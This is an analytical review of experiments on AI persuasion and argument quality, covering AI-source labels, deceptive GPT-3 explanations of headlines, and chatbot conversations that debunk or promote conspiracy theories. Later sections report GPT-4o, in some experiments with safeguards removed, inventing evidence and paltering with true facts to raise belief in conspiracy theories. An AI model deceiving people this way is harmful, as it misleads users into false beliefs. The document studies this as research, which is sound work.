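The reason the human label had such a large effect is less clear. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people relied on the label instead of examining the comments. Participants who saw either of the human-led labels did finish sooner, in roughly 25 minutes instead of 28. But they may also have noticed the fallacies and been kinder to a human author. The results without a label resembled those for AI, which is odd because many readers would presumably assume that a person wrote an ordinary news comment.

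The size of the penalty probably depends on the setting. Participants had just read a brief introduction to fallacies, half the comments contained a fallacy, and the task was to judge logic, all of which would encourage them to look for flaws. They were also reading comments by strangers, and might defer more to an AI they had chosen to consult about medicine or law.

The penalty of 1.28 shows that people can tell sound comments from fallacious ones when the comments carry an AI label. But the experiment did not measure belief change, so people might still find both kinds equally persuasive. The penalty is also an average over very different flaws. Participants were more likely to accept hasty generalisations and false dilemmas than slippery slopes or appeals to the majority, so an experiment that used only hasty generalisations might find a weaker effect of argument quality.

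### What makes flaws harder to notice

Emotional language can hide a fallacy without making the argument much more convincing. In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) had language models write 800 emotional versions of 200 short fallacious arguments from educational websites. The models inserted loaded words, added a vivid image or told a personal story. Three people read each argument, chose which of five fallacies it contained, if any, and rated how convincing it was from 1 to 5.

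The share of arguments that readers identified as fallacious fell from about 91% to 86%, a relative drop of 5.5%. Readers also became worse at naming the type of fallacy. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of each fallacy type they found with the share of their labels that were correct, fell by 14.5%, from 0.56 to about 0.48. Convincingness rose by only 0.04 standard deviations.

That small rise is about what one would expect from the small drop in detection. Readers rated arguments about 1 standard deviation more convincing when they saw no fallacy in them than when they saw one. If readers see no fallacy in an additional 5% of arguments, the average rating should rise by about 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 standard deviations. So the result doesn't show that noticing a fallacy has little effect. However, some readers may have overlooked fallacies because they already found the argument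 convincing, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of noticing.

Rewriting arguments to add loaded words or personal stories lowered the F1 score to about 0.47 for both types, but stories made the arguments slightly more convincing, while loaded words made them slightly less so. Readers who felt enjoyment identified fallacies better than those who felt fear or sadness, but all three groups found the arguments more convincing than readers who felt no emotion did. The researchers did not control which emotion people felt, so the emotions may not have caused these differences.

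The study included no sound arguments for comparison, so it can't show whether readers who called fewer arguments fallacious had become less able to spot fallacies or just less willing to report them. In an earlier check of a broader set of rewrites, the models also preserved the fallacious reasoning only 89% of the time, so some of the emotional arguments may have been less flawed than the originals.

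A confident tone has a similar effect. In the experiment with planted errors, Park and colleagues found that confident wording lowered the odds that someone would report an error by about 39%, compared with neutral wording, but did not significantly change agreement. If half the readers would report an error after neutral wording, about 38% would do so after confident wording. If each reader who no longer reported an error agreed 1.3 points more, average agreement would rise by about 0.15 points, which is too little for a study of this size to detect reliably.

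Arguments against the AI's answer may make errors easier to notice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct, with a bonus for good judgments. The accuracy figures imply the following acceptance rates.

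| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 points |
| Explanation supporting the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 21 points |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that supporting explanations and full reasoning persuade people without informing them. Their results don't clearly support this, because both kinds of support raised acceptance of right answers much more than acceptance of wrong ones. Presenting arguments on both sides was the only one of these approaches that lowered acceptance of wrong answers. But with 25 people per condition, chance could account for most of these differences, so the study suggests, but doesn't establish, that presenting both sides helps people reject wrong answers.

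### Experiments that vary both quality and source

The most direct way to test whether an AI label makes belief change depend less on argument quality is to show people strong and weak arguments, labeled as written by an AI or by a human, and measure their beliefs before and after. Few experiments come close to this design.

The closest study is *Can you tell I used ChatGPT?* (Karabelnicoff and Madsen, 2025). It analysed responses from 232 full-time employees, who each read four fictional work emails in which one colleague advised another. The argument was either strong (based on statistics and other data) or weak (based on personal opinion), and the sender was either reliable or unreliable. For half the participants, every email ended with the words "Edited by ChatGPT". Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely the recipient was to follow the advice, before and after reading it.

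Strong arguments raised the ratings 18.7 points more than weak ones, and reliable senders raised them 20.9 points more than unreliable ones. Emails with the ChatGPT label raised them 7.2 points less than emails without it. The label did not significantly change the effect of argument quality (p = .50). Judging from the reported tests, that effect differed by about 2 points between labeled and unlabeled emails, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The label therefore reduced overall persuasion but had at most a moderate effect on how much argument quality mattered.

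This result is compatible with Nahar and colleagues' finding that labels changed the fallacy penalty by two-thirds. An email that a colleague wrote and ChatGPT edited is most like a comment labelled as by a "human with AI assistance", and the penalty for that label (0.49) was close to that for a human author (0.42). Both experiments suggest that knowing a human writer had some help from AI makes little difference to how well people distinguish good arguments from bad ones.

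*Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels* (Teigen, Madsen and colleagues, 2024) compared statistical arguments with stories. GPT-4 wrote arguments of about 100 words on health, finance and politics, including one for an imaginary stomach drug. The researchers attributed them to an AI, an AI trained on the subject, an average citizen or a human expert. The 199 participants rated how likely a fictional character was to follow the advice. They gave statistical arguments higher ratings on all three topics, and people in a pilot study had also considered them stronger.

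The advantage of statistics over stories differed significantly between labels for politics (p = .013), but not for health or finance. In politics, the statistical argument scored 74.3 and the story 46.9 under the "trained AI" label, while no other label produced a significant difference. The label may therefore have increased the effect of argument type for politics, which is the opposite of dulling scrutiny. This is weak evidence, because there were only about 25 people per combination of label and argument type and the other two topics showed no similar result.

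Both experiments asked participants to predict what someone else would do. People may expect good data to persuade a colleague and still not respond to the data themselves. The emails also let each participant compare strong and weak advice, which may have made the difference in quality more obvious.

Other studies measure people's own beliefs but don't vary the quality of the arguments. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policies, including geoengineering and pay for college athletes, with an AI label, a human label or no label. The AI label did not make the messages less persuasive. By contrast, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* found that a chatbot reduced people's confidence in their conspiracy beliefs by 5.9 points more when they thought they were talking to a human, even though its prompt was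 the same.

One reason better experiments are rare may be that detecting small differences between slopes takes a large sample. But a moderately large experiment could still test the strongest version of the claim, that an AI label removes most of the slope.

### Why participants' own ratings cannot measure quality

People may call an argument strong because it persuaded them or because they trust its source. This could limit what researchers learn from the much simpler method of having each participant rate the strength of the argument they read and testing whether higher ratings go with more belief change.

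*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) shows how ratings can mislead. The researchers asked 1,269 people whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five others. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing, either with or without an argument. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor.

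When ChatGPT gave an argument, 70% of those advised to push said pushing was right, compared with 27% of those advised against it, a gap of 43 points. Without an argument, the gap was 54 points (77% against 23%). The rough 95% interval for the argument's effect on this gap is −25 to +3 points, so the arguments added little or nothing to the influence of the advice. For the moral advisor, the gap was 57 points with an argument and 59 without.

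People nevertheless rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 out of 6, compared with 3.29 without one). They could apparently tell that the advice was better supported, but this did not affect their judgment. Among people who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought it came from a moral advisor (4.31 compared with 3.79), even though the text was the same.

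Krügel and colleagues argue that people found the advice plausible because they had followed it, and that those advised by ChatGPT exaggerated its plausibility to make up for the chatbot's lack of moral authority. This may be right, but people might also expect an AI to reason well. Either way, the ratings don't measure only the text's quality, since they changed when the same text had a different label.

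Some evidence suggests that people's judgments of a message come before persuasion. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* analysed two sets of survey data on messages that appeal to fear. A model in which people are persuaded because they think the message is effective fitted the data better than one in which they think it is effective because it persuaded them. Even if judgments usually come first, people's own ratings can still give a misleading estimate of how belief change depends on argument quality.

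Suppose 100 people read the same argument. Half of them trust AI, so they change their belief by 20 points and rate the argument 8 out of 10. The other half don't trust AI, so they don't change their belief and rate the argument 4. A regression of belief change on these ratings gives a slope of 20 / 4 = 5 points per point of rated strength, although the quality of the argument did not vary. In an experiment covered later, people rated an AI's arguments for a conspiracy theory as stronger than its arguments against one. For the same reason, this doesn't show that the arguments for it were better.

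Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning strong and weak arguments at random, or by using average ratings from a separate group. A reader's trust in AI cannot affect other people's ratings. But these ratings are still a kind of audience pretest and have the same drawbacks.

Participants' ratings of argument quality are still useful as an outcome. If people rate randomly assigned strong arguments higher than weak ones but change their beliefs equally in response to both, they probably noticed the difference but didn't let it affect how far they were persuaded. Because asking for a rating can make people more critical, researchers could ask only half the participants and compare how much belief change depends on argument quality in each half.

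## Experiments that remove evidence or logical support

Because participants' ratings are a poor guide to argument quality, researchers have to change the arguments themselves and measure the effect on belief. One experiment compared AI-written explanations that support their conclusion with ones that don't. Another removed nearly all the evidence and reasoning and measured how much persuasion remained.

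### Explanations that fail to support their conclusion

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had 1,192 Americans each judge 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI system's verdict on it and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, such as "This is false", while others also read an explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model.

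The researchers generated the explanations by having GPT-3 complete phrases such as "This is TRUE because", whether or not the statement was true. They called an explanation "honest" if it defended a correct verdict and "deceptive" if it defended a wrong one. The final set had 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation, and 28 trivia statements.

The researchers then coded each explanation as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict, and invalid otherwise. Each researcher independently broke the explanations into premises, inferences and conclusions, and they settled disagreements by discussion. For example, one deceptive explanation said that Anthony Fauci was honoured for his HIV research, to defend the false headline that he had won the Nobel Peace Prize. They coded this as invalid because people can be honoured for research without winning that prize.

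Some of the validity codes are debatable. The headline "Elon Musk offers to buy and then delete Facebook" came with the explanation that Musk had offered to buy Facebook. The researchers coded this explanation as valid, although it leaves out the deletion. A headline saying Joe Biden had no nuclear launch codes came with the explanation that he had no access to the procedures for ordering a nuclear strike. They coded this explanation as invalid, although it supports the headline fairly well. The validity codes therefore only roughly separate well-supported verdicts from badly supported ones.

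The regression for headlines implies these average ratings after the feedback:

| Headline | Explanation | AI said "true" | AI said "false" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | Valid | 2.58 | 1.66 | 0.92 |
| False | Invalid | 2.35 | 1.78 | 0.57 |
| True | Valid | 3.70 | 2.48 | 1.22 |
| True | Invalid | 3.72 | 2.46 | 1.26 |

For false headlines, the AI's verdict made a difference of 0.92 rating points when its explanation was valid and 0.57 when it was invalid. This gap is the study's main result on argument quality (β = −0.35, p = .02, where β is the regression coefficient in rating points). Deceptive explanations raised belief in false headlines less when they were invalid. One sentence in the preprint reverses this finding, stating that invalid explanations increased belief. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*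 (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), corrects the sentence but covers only the 589 people who rated headlines.

For true headlines, validity made almost no difference (1.22 points against 1.26). Danry and colleagues report this effect as non-significant (p = .13) and conclude that validity matters when the AI defends a falsehood but not when it attacks a truth. But in their regression, that p-value tests whether validity mattered more for false headlines than for true ones, so the result doesn't establish whether the effect of validity differs between the two.

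Validity had no significant effect for trivia either (β = −0.13, p = .50). This is unsurprising because deceptive explanations of false trivia persuaded people no more than the bare verdict did, and validity can't matter if people ignore the explanation.

### How much the validity result can bear

The result for false headlines depends on very few texts. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, and 4 of their deceptive explanations were valid and 7 were invalid. No headline had both a valid and an invalid deceptive explanation, so comparing valid with invalid explanations also means comparing different headlines. For example, the headline about Musk and Facebook had a valid explanation, while the one saying that Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantanamo Bay had an invalid one. Many people would reject the Cheney headline whatever the AI wrote.

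Suppose the believability of headlines has a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A comparison of 4 headlines with 7 others then has a standard error of at least √(0.3²/4 + 0.3²/7) = 0.19 points. In the table, ratings after valid and invalid deceptive explanations of false headlines differ by 0.23 points (2.58 − 2.35), so chance differences between headlines could account for the whole difference. Including the honest explanations in the regression doesn't solve this problem, because a headline with an invalid deceptive explanation often had a valid honest one.

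Danry and colleagues write that they used only ratings from people who had read explanations, but their analysis probably also included people who saw only a verdict, and sorted their ratings by the validity of explanations they never read. That would dilute any real effect of validity and mix in differences between headlines. The regression table lists 11,780 ratings, the total for all headlines, whereas people who read explanations would have given about 6,000. The coefficients also fit the larger number better. Elsewhere in the preprint, the verdict makes a difference of 1.03 points for false headlines among people who read explanations, but no mixture of the four averages for false headlines in the table above could produce a difference larger than 0.92.

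To check for some confounds, the researchers compared the explanations on word count, sentiment, grade level and subjectivity, and found no significant differences between conditions. These conditions seem to be honest and deceptive, though, and interpreting the quality slope requires knowing whether *valid and invalid* explanations were alike. Length may well have mattered, since in a later analysis of deceptive explanations, each extra word was associated with about 0.03 points less persuasion for true headlines (p = .004), though not for false ones.

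A different measure of support gave a result in the same direction. The researchers had GPT-4 split each explanation into premises and estimate, from 0 to 1, how likely the public would be to think that each one supported the verdict. For false headlines, a deceptive explanation that scored 0.1 higher was associated with a rating about 0.13 points higher (p < .001). The score is closer to a prediction of public opinion than to a test of logic, and the analysis uses the same few headlines. Still, the result makes it somewhat more likely that people were responding to how well the explanation supported the verdict.

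These results are weak evidence that better arguments change beliefs more. They are stronger evidence against the idea that any explanation will persuade people, which goes back to a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer in which people complied with requests that came with an empty reason. A better version of the study would include both a valid and an invalid explanation for each headline, and use far more headlines.

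### Why deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones

In the same study, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. For false headlines, the average change was 0.68 points after a deceptive explanation and 0.39 after an honest one. For true headlines, the averages were 0.94 and 0.54, respectively. These results don't show that people prefer bad arguments or that they can't tell them from good ones.

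One reason is that people already had some idea which headlines were true. The reported averages imply that they first rated false headlines at about 2.0 and true ones at about 3.3, assuming that nearly everyone who changed their rating moved toward the AI's verdict. An honest explanation of a false headline could therefore lower the rating by only about 1 point, while a deceptive one could raise it by about 3. Honest explanations of false headlines moved ratings by a larger share of the possible distance (39%, against 23% for deceptive ones).

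An ideal reasoner would show a similar asymmetry. Someone who thinks a headline is 25% likely to be true should move up 25 points, to 50%, after seeing evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 3, but down only 15 points, to 10%, after seeing equally strong evidence against it.

Limited room on the scale can't explain the result for true headlines, because people started near the middle. Deceptive explanations still moved them further than honest ones, as a share of the available distance (about 41% against 31%). Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may be more novel or emotional, as false news tends to be.

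Another possibility is that an AI free to lie can make up whatever premise would settle the question. The headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland" was true. The deceptive explanation for calling it false was that Biden had never visited troops in Poland, which would be decisive if it were correct. The honest explanation was that Biden had been in Poland in March, which leaves open whether he visited any troops. A reader who can't check either statement and judges only how well each supports its verdict should find the deceptive explanation stronger. People who are sensitive to logical support can therefore end up further from the truth.

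The bare verdict also accounted for most of the effect. Everyone received a verdict, so the effect is measured as the difference between people told "true" and people told "false". For false headlines, this difference was 0.71 points with the verdict alone and 1.03 with an explanation. For true headlines, it was 1.01 and 1.41. Explanations thus added only about 0.3 to 0.4 points, and changing their quality could be expected to affect only that portion, unless a bad explanation also made people doubt the verdict.

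### Persuasion without evidence or reasoning

*Just the Facts*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, tested what happens when the AI gives almost no reasons. In two experiments, 2,193 American adults described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A language model summarised the theory in one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then talked with an AI that tried to change their mind, and rated the sentence again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was 50 or above.

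The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. In the baseline version, the AI answered each person's stated reasons with evidence and counterarguments over three rounds. Seven other versions each changed one thing. In the table, belief change is the average fall in belief. The third column gives the difference from the baseline, adjusted for people's first ratings, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true difference with 95% probability, given the model).

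| Version | Belief change | Difference from baseline | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.9 | | |
| No evidence or reasoning | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) | 11.4 for a difference |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) | 9.1 for no difference |
| Shorter replies | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) | 4.4 for no difference |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) | 8.8 for no difference |
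| People warned that the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) | 6.5 for no difference |
| Summary leaves out the person's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) | 5.3 for no difference |
| Belief rated before people gave their evidence | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) | 8.8 for no difference |

Only the version without evidence or reasoning was clearly less persuasive. In that version, 5.7% of the people who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it, compared with 16.5% in the baseline version.

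The 3.8 points that remained may overstate the AI's effect, because the first experiment had no control group. In the second, people who talked with the AI about an unrelated topic lowered their ratings by 1.4 points. If the same decrease occurred in the first, the AI's effect was about 2.4 points without evidence and 9.5 with it, and evidence and reasoning would account for roughly three-quarters of the effect.

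The Bayes factors in favour of no difference are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers compared no difference with a hypothesis in which differences had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is implausibly large when the whole effect is 11 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the Bayes factor for shorter replies falls from 4.4 to 2.1, while the one for removing evidence rises from 11.4 to 38.5.

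The experiment also had limited power, with an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 6 or 7 points, or more than half the baseline effect. For instance, the warning that the AI would try to persuade could have reduced the effect by up to 6 points without the experiment showing it clearly. This limitation doesn't affect the result for evidence, because the researchers did detect a difference there.

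### What the AI did instead of giving reasons

In the no-evidence version, the AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. Its first message encouraged empathy in 91% of conversations, for example by asking the participant to think about the victims and first responders of 9/11. It also told more stories and used more analogies. It cited a credible source in 2% of first messages, compared with 80% at baseline, and made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 12.

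This version therefore differs from the baseline in more than evidence. It was also shorter, but length is unlikely to explain the difference in persuasion, because the version with shorter replies used even fewer words and persuaded people at least as well as the baseline.

A more serious problem is that participants had just given the AI their reasons for believing the theory. An AI that responds with sympathy and a metaphor may seem to have no answer to those reasons, and a sensible person could take that as a sign the theory is hard to refute. The 3.8 points therefore don't reliably measure how far people will move on an AI's word alone. A plain statement of disagreement might have had a larger or smaller effect.

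The researchers also examined which features of the AI's messages were associated with larger changes in belief. GPT-4o rated the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which a statistical analysis grouped into five categories. Controlling for the version of the prompt, messages that scored one standard deviation higher on facts and rebuttal were associated with 4.9 points more belief change, and those that scored one standard deviation higher on sources and experts with 3.2 points more. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy had no clear association with belief change. These correlations support the experimental result, but the AI probably has more evidence against some theories than others, and people may also give up those theories most easily.

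### Evidence against almost none

Belief change fell from 10.9 points when the AI gave reasonably good reasons to 3.8 when it gave hardly any. The AI disagreed with people in both versions, so they weren't simply adopting its opinion. The experiment didn't test bad reasons or anything else in between, so the drop doesn't show that belief change depends steeply on argument quality.

The experiment can't distinguish between two hypothetical groups of people who both move 4 points without evidence and 11 points with good evidence, but who respond differently to bad evidence. In the first group, bad evidence moves people 5 points, so the slope between bad and good evidence is 6. In the second, bad evidence moves people 10 points, so the slope is only 1. People in the second group respond to hearing something that sounds like evidence, but barely respond to its quality.

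A version in which the AI gave poor evidence would have distinguished them. The AI could have relied on irrelevant facts, studies that don't support its point, or arguments that beg the question, while matching the baseline on length, tone and number of claims. A related question is whether the AI can also persuade people *toward* a conspiracy theory, since most of the good evidence would then be against its position.

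The headline study by Danry and colleagues tried to compare good explanations with bad ones, since its invalid explanations still looked like explanations. But its result depends on a handful of texts. The conspiracy study avoids this weakness because it covered whatever theories people believed.

### How much evidence people need

Evidence mattered a great deal, but more of it did not always help. In the version with shorter replies, the AI wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226 and made about 18 factual claims instead of 26. Belief change was 2.7 points higher than at baseline, and a loss of more than 1.5 points is unlikely given the credible interval. At the 0.30 points per claim that Hackenburg and colleagues found for political issues, losing eight or nine claims should have reduced belief change by about 2.6 points.

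This might be because the AI was selective about what to cut. When told to be brief, it scored 1.1 standard deviations lower on rapport but only 0.35 lower on facts and rebuttal. Someone who has heard the best 18 points against a theory probably gains little from the next eight. The researchers suggest that finding the right counterevidence is what matters, which would make quality more important than quantity, but they didn't vary quality directly.

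The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether changing people's beliefs requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 in the control group. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (95% credible interval 58% to 101%), although it contained only about 19 claims and the conversation contained about 43.

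The conversation probably had a larger effect than the single message (97% probability in the analysis). The Bayes factor slightly favours no difference (2.1), but again this is because the rival hypothesis allowed for very large differences.

Researchers could use the single-message result to design better experiments. If one message can produce most of the effect, they don't need live conversations. They could have a model write a strong and a weak reply to each person's reasons, check both replies for quality and length, and then show each person one at random.

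### Trust in the AI

People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, as would be expected if they were deferring to it. *Just the Facts* combined its second experiment with two earlier ones by the same researchers, for a total of 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI before the conversation. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale was associated with a 2.1-point larger drop in belief (95% credible interval 1.1 to 3.2). The AI lowered belief by 10.7 points among people whose trust was one standard deviation below average and by 17.4 points among those one standard deviation above.

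Trust therefore matters, but people with little trust still changed their minds. If the relationship is linear, even someone at the bottom of the trust scale would move by about 7 points.

In the headline study, people who trusted the AI more were more influenced by its wrong verdicts. Adding an explanation did not significantly change this relationship. But Danry and colleagues measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported trusting the AI because they had just agreed with it.

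Trust could have this effect even if people weigh every argument carefully. Suppose the AI tells someone who doubts the moon landing that a horizontal rod held out the Apollo flag. This answers the objection that a flag can't fly without wind, but only if there was a rod. Someone who thinks chatbots often make things up has little reason to be persuaded. The effect of trust would be better evidence of deference if it were just as large in the no-evidence version, where the AI offered almost no facts to doubt.

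## AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories

Most of the good evidence about a false conspiracy theory counts against it. If people respond to how well evidence supports a conclusion, an AI arguing for the theory should persuade them less than one arguing against it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,724 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and a July revision added a fourth experiment and slightly changed the earlier figures.

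Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then chatted with GPT-4o, which was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. The analysis included only people whose first rating was between 25 and 75. The model was allowed to lie and invent evidence in the first two experiments, but was instructed to use only accurate arguments in the third.

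The table gives the July figures. Belief change is positive when people moved toward the side the AI argued for, and accuracy is the average score, out of 100, of the AI's claims.

| Experiment | Belief change, AI for | Belief change, AI against | Accuracy, AI for | Accuracy, AI against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 65 | 77 |
| 2. Standard model | 11.9 | 12.9 | 67.5 | 87 |
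| 3. Standard model, accurate arguments only | 4.6 | 11.0 | 86 | 90 |

A separate AI model with web access scored the accuracy of the 12 or 13 claims per conversation that were checkable and relevant to the theory. In the second experiment, 22.8% of the claims for the theories scored below 40, which the researchers counted as false, compared with 4.5% of the claims against them. The same model classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI that argued against a theory was nearly always arguing for the truth.

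One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o gave invented evidence for this, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation, in which the AI corrected the false claims. Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory received a correction like this. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to 5.8 points below its starting level. Participants also learned that the AI in the first conversation had misled them, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the corrected facts alone.

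The effect of arguing against the theories resembles the result of a 2024 *Science* article by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, which used the same kind of conversation. *Science* has since published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistencies in how the three researchers applied their screening criteria. They reported the inconsistencies to the journal after investigating problems with their public dataset. They say that a reanalysis supports their findings, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The newer experiments recruited new participants, so the problems with the old dataset don't affect them.

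### Whether the first two experiments show a flat slope

The *truth advantage* is how much more an AI persuades people when it argues for a true claim than when it argues for a false one. It was −1.5 points in the first experiment (95% interval −4.0 to 1.0) and +1.0 in the second (−1.7 to 3.6). If 5 points is the smallest difference that matters, both results pass an equivalence test. This is good evidence that, on average, GPT-4o persuaded unsure people about equally well in either direction.

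The exact figure is less certain because there was no control group. A general fall in belief would make the AI look more persuasive against a theory and less persuasive for it, so this drift would count twice here, whereas it usually cancels out of a quality slope. In *Just the Facts*, belief fell by 1.4 points among people who discussed an unrelated topic. The same drift in the first experiment would mean the AI's real effects were 15.0 points for the theories and 10.7 against them, a truth advantage of −4.3. But the control group in *Just the Facts* started out as believers, and people who start near the middle of the scale probably drift less.

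Even if the AI were exactly as persuasive arguing for conspiracy theories as against them, that would not show that belief change doesn't depend on argument quality. Costello and colleagues did not grade how well the arguments supported their conclusions, and the two sides differed in several other ways.

In the first experiment, people who heard arguments for a conspiracy theory rated the AI 6.15 out of 10 for giving them new information, while those who heard arguments against one rated it 5.14. New evidence should change beliefs more than evidence people have already taken into account.

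Participants also found the AI more collaborative when it argued for the theory (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than when it argued against it (0.41). Costello and colleagues suggest this was because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued against those theories challenged their judgment.

An AI that is allowed to invent evidence can make up any premise that would support its conclusion. The AI arguing against a conspiracy theory was also allowed to do this but had less need to, because it could find real evidence.

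Novelty and agreeableness could hide the effect of argument quality on belief change. If better evidence added 5 points to the effect of arguments against a conspiracy theory, and novelty and a friendlier tone added 5 points to the effect of arguments for it, the two sides would appear equally persuasive.

An AI that is free to invent evidence can make a false claim look better supported to a reader who can't check it, as with the deceptive explanations in Danry and colleagues' headline study. For example, it could invent a leaked government order to spray chemicals, which would be excellent evidence of a spraying programme if it were real.

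Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them, by 4.11 to 3.84 out of 5 in the first experiment and by a similar gap in the second. These ratings are evidence against the idea that participants accepted the arguments for the theories despite thinking they were poor, but they can't show which arguments were actually better.

The choice of participants may also have kept the truth advantage small. On factual questions, Jones and colleagues estimated the advantage at about 1 point for people who began 50% confident in their answer and 17 points for people who began 90% confident.

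### Large changes in belief

Belief change was distributed differently in the two conditions, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Smaller shifts were more common when it argued for the theory. Apparently, many people came to think that a theory might have some merit, and fewer gave one up almost completely.

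Part of this difference probably comes from the scale. First ratings averaged 55, and the reported effect sizes imply a standard deviation of about 11. If the ratings were roughly bell-shaped, about a third of people started above 60, too high to rise 40 points, and about a tenth started below 40, too low to fall that far. Among people with enough room to move, the figures would be roughly 18% and 10%, still a sizeable gap.

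Very strong evidence should produce very large changes in belief, and some false theories face a decisive objection that no true claim in their favour can match. The pattern is therefore consistent with people responding to argument quality in at least some conversations. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers looked for the pattern after seeing the data.

The July revision also reports a difference in favour of the truth in the mock social media posts that participants wrote. Arguments against a theory greatly improved these posts, while arguments for one had little effect. People may become more confident in a theory without being ready to repeat it in public.

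### What happened when the AI had to be accurate

In the third experiment, instructing the AI to use only accurate arguments cut persuasion toward the theories from 11.9 points to 4.6. Persuasion against them fell only from 12.9 to 11.0, which could easily be due to chance. The instruction left little to correct in the arguments against the theories, since their claims already scored 87 for accuracy.

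One reason for the drop is that the model sometimes stopped arguing for the theory. It tried to promote the theory in about 85% of conversations, compared with 97% in the second experiment. The researchers read 60 of the other conversations and found that the model often began by promoting the theory, then argued against it as it brought in accurate information. Conversations in which the model did not comply lowered belief by 14.4 points on average (95% interval 7.8 to 21.0).

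The model was also less persuasive when it did comply. The January version of the paper gives an overall effect of 4.8 points, which implies an effect of about 8.1 points in the compliant conversations:

> (0.854 × 8.1) − (0.146 × 14.4) = 4.8

Of the 7.1-point drop from the second experiment, then, weaker persuasion accounts for about 3.8 points and non-compliance for about 3.3. (The January text describes the effect in compliant conversations as 67% smaller than in the second experiment and 58% smaller than in the first. Those percentages look like the share of the effect that remained, since 8.1 is about two-thirds of 11.9.)

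The model might have complied mainly on topics where the theory was easier to defend. To check this, Costello and colleagues generated opening replies for both sides of each topic and kept only the topics on which the model would argue either side. On those topics, it was still 3.2 points less persuasive when arguing for the theory than against it (95% interval 0.2 to 6.1).

This is the study's best sign that people respond to argument quality. Once both sides had to rely on accurate claims, the side with better factual support was more persuasive. The evidence is modest because the interval nearly reaches zero, the July revision treats the experiment as exploratory, and the researchers recruited its participants separately from those in the second experiment. The instruction asked for sound logic as well as true claims, and it may have made the model hedge more.

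The fourth experiment tested several newer models with their standard safeguards in place and permission to lie. Costello and colleagues again found no consistent truth advantage. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories, so safeguards can affect how much a model misleads people even if they are no better at resisting its arguments.

### How true statements mislead

Even when instructed to be accurate, the AI raised belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues attribute this partly to *paltering*. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines this as actively using true statements to create a false impression, and distinguishes it from lying, which uses false statements, and from passively leaving out relevant information.

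The US Army released chemicals over American cities in secret tests during the Cold War. An AI could mention this in support of the theory that airliners spray chemicals today. The statement would get a high accuracy score, and it makes the theory slightly more plausible. It becomes misleading when the AI lists many similar facts but never mentions that aircraft leave white trails because water vapour freezes in cold air.

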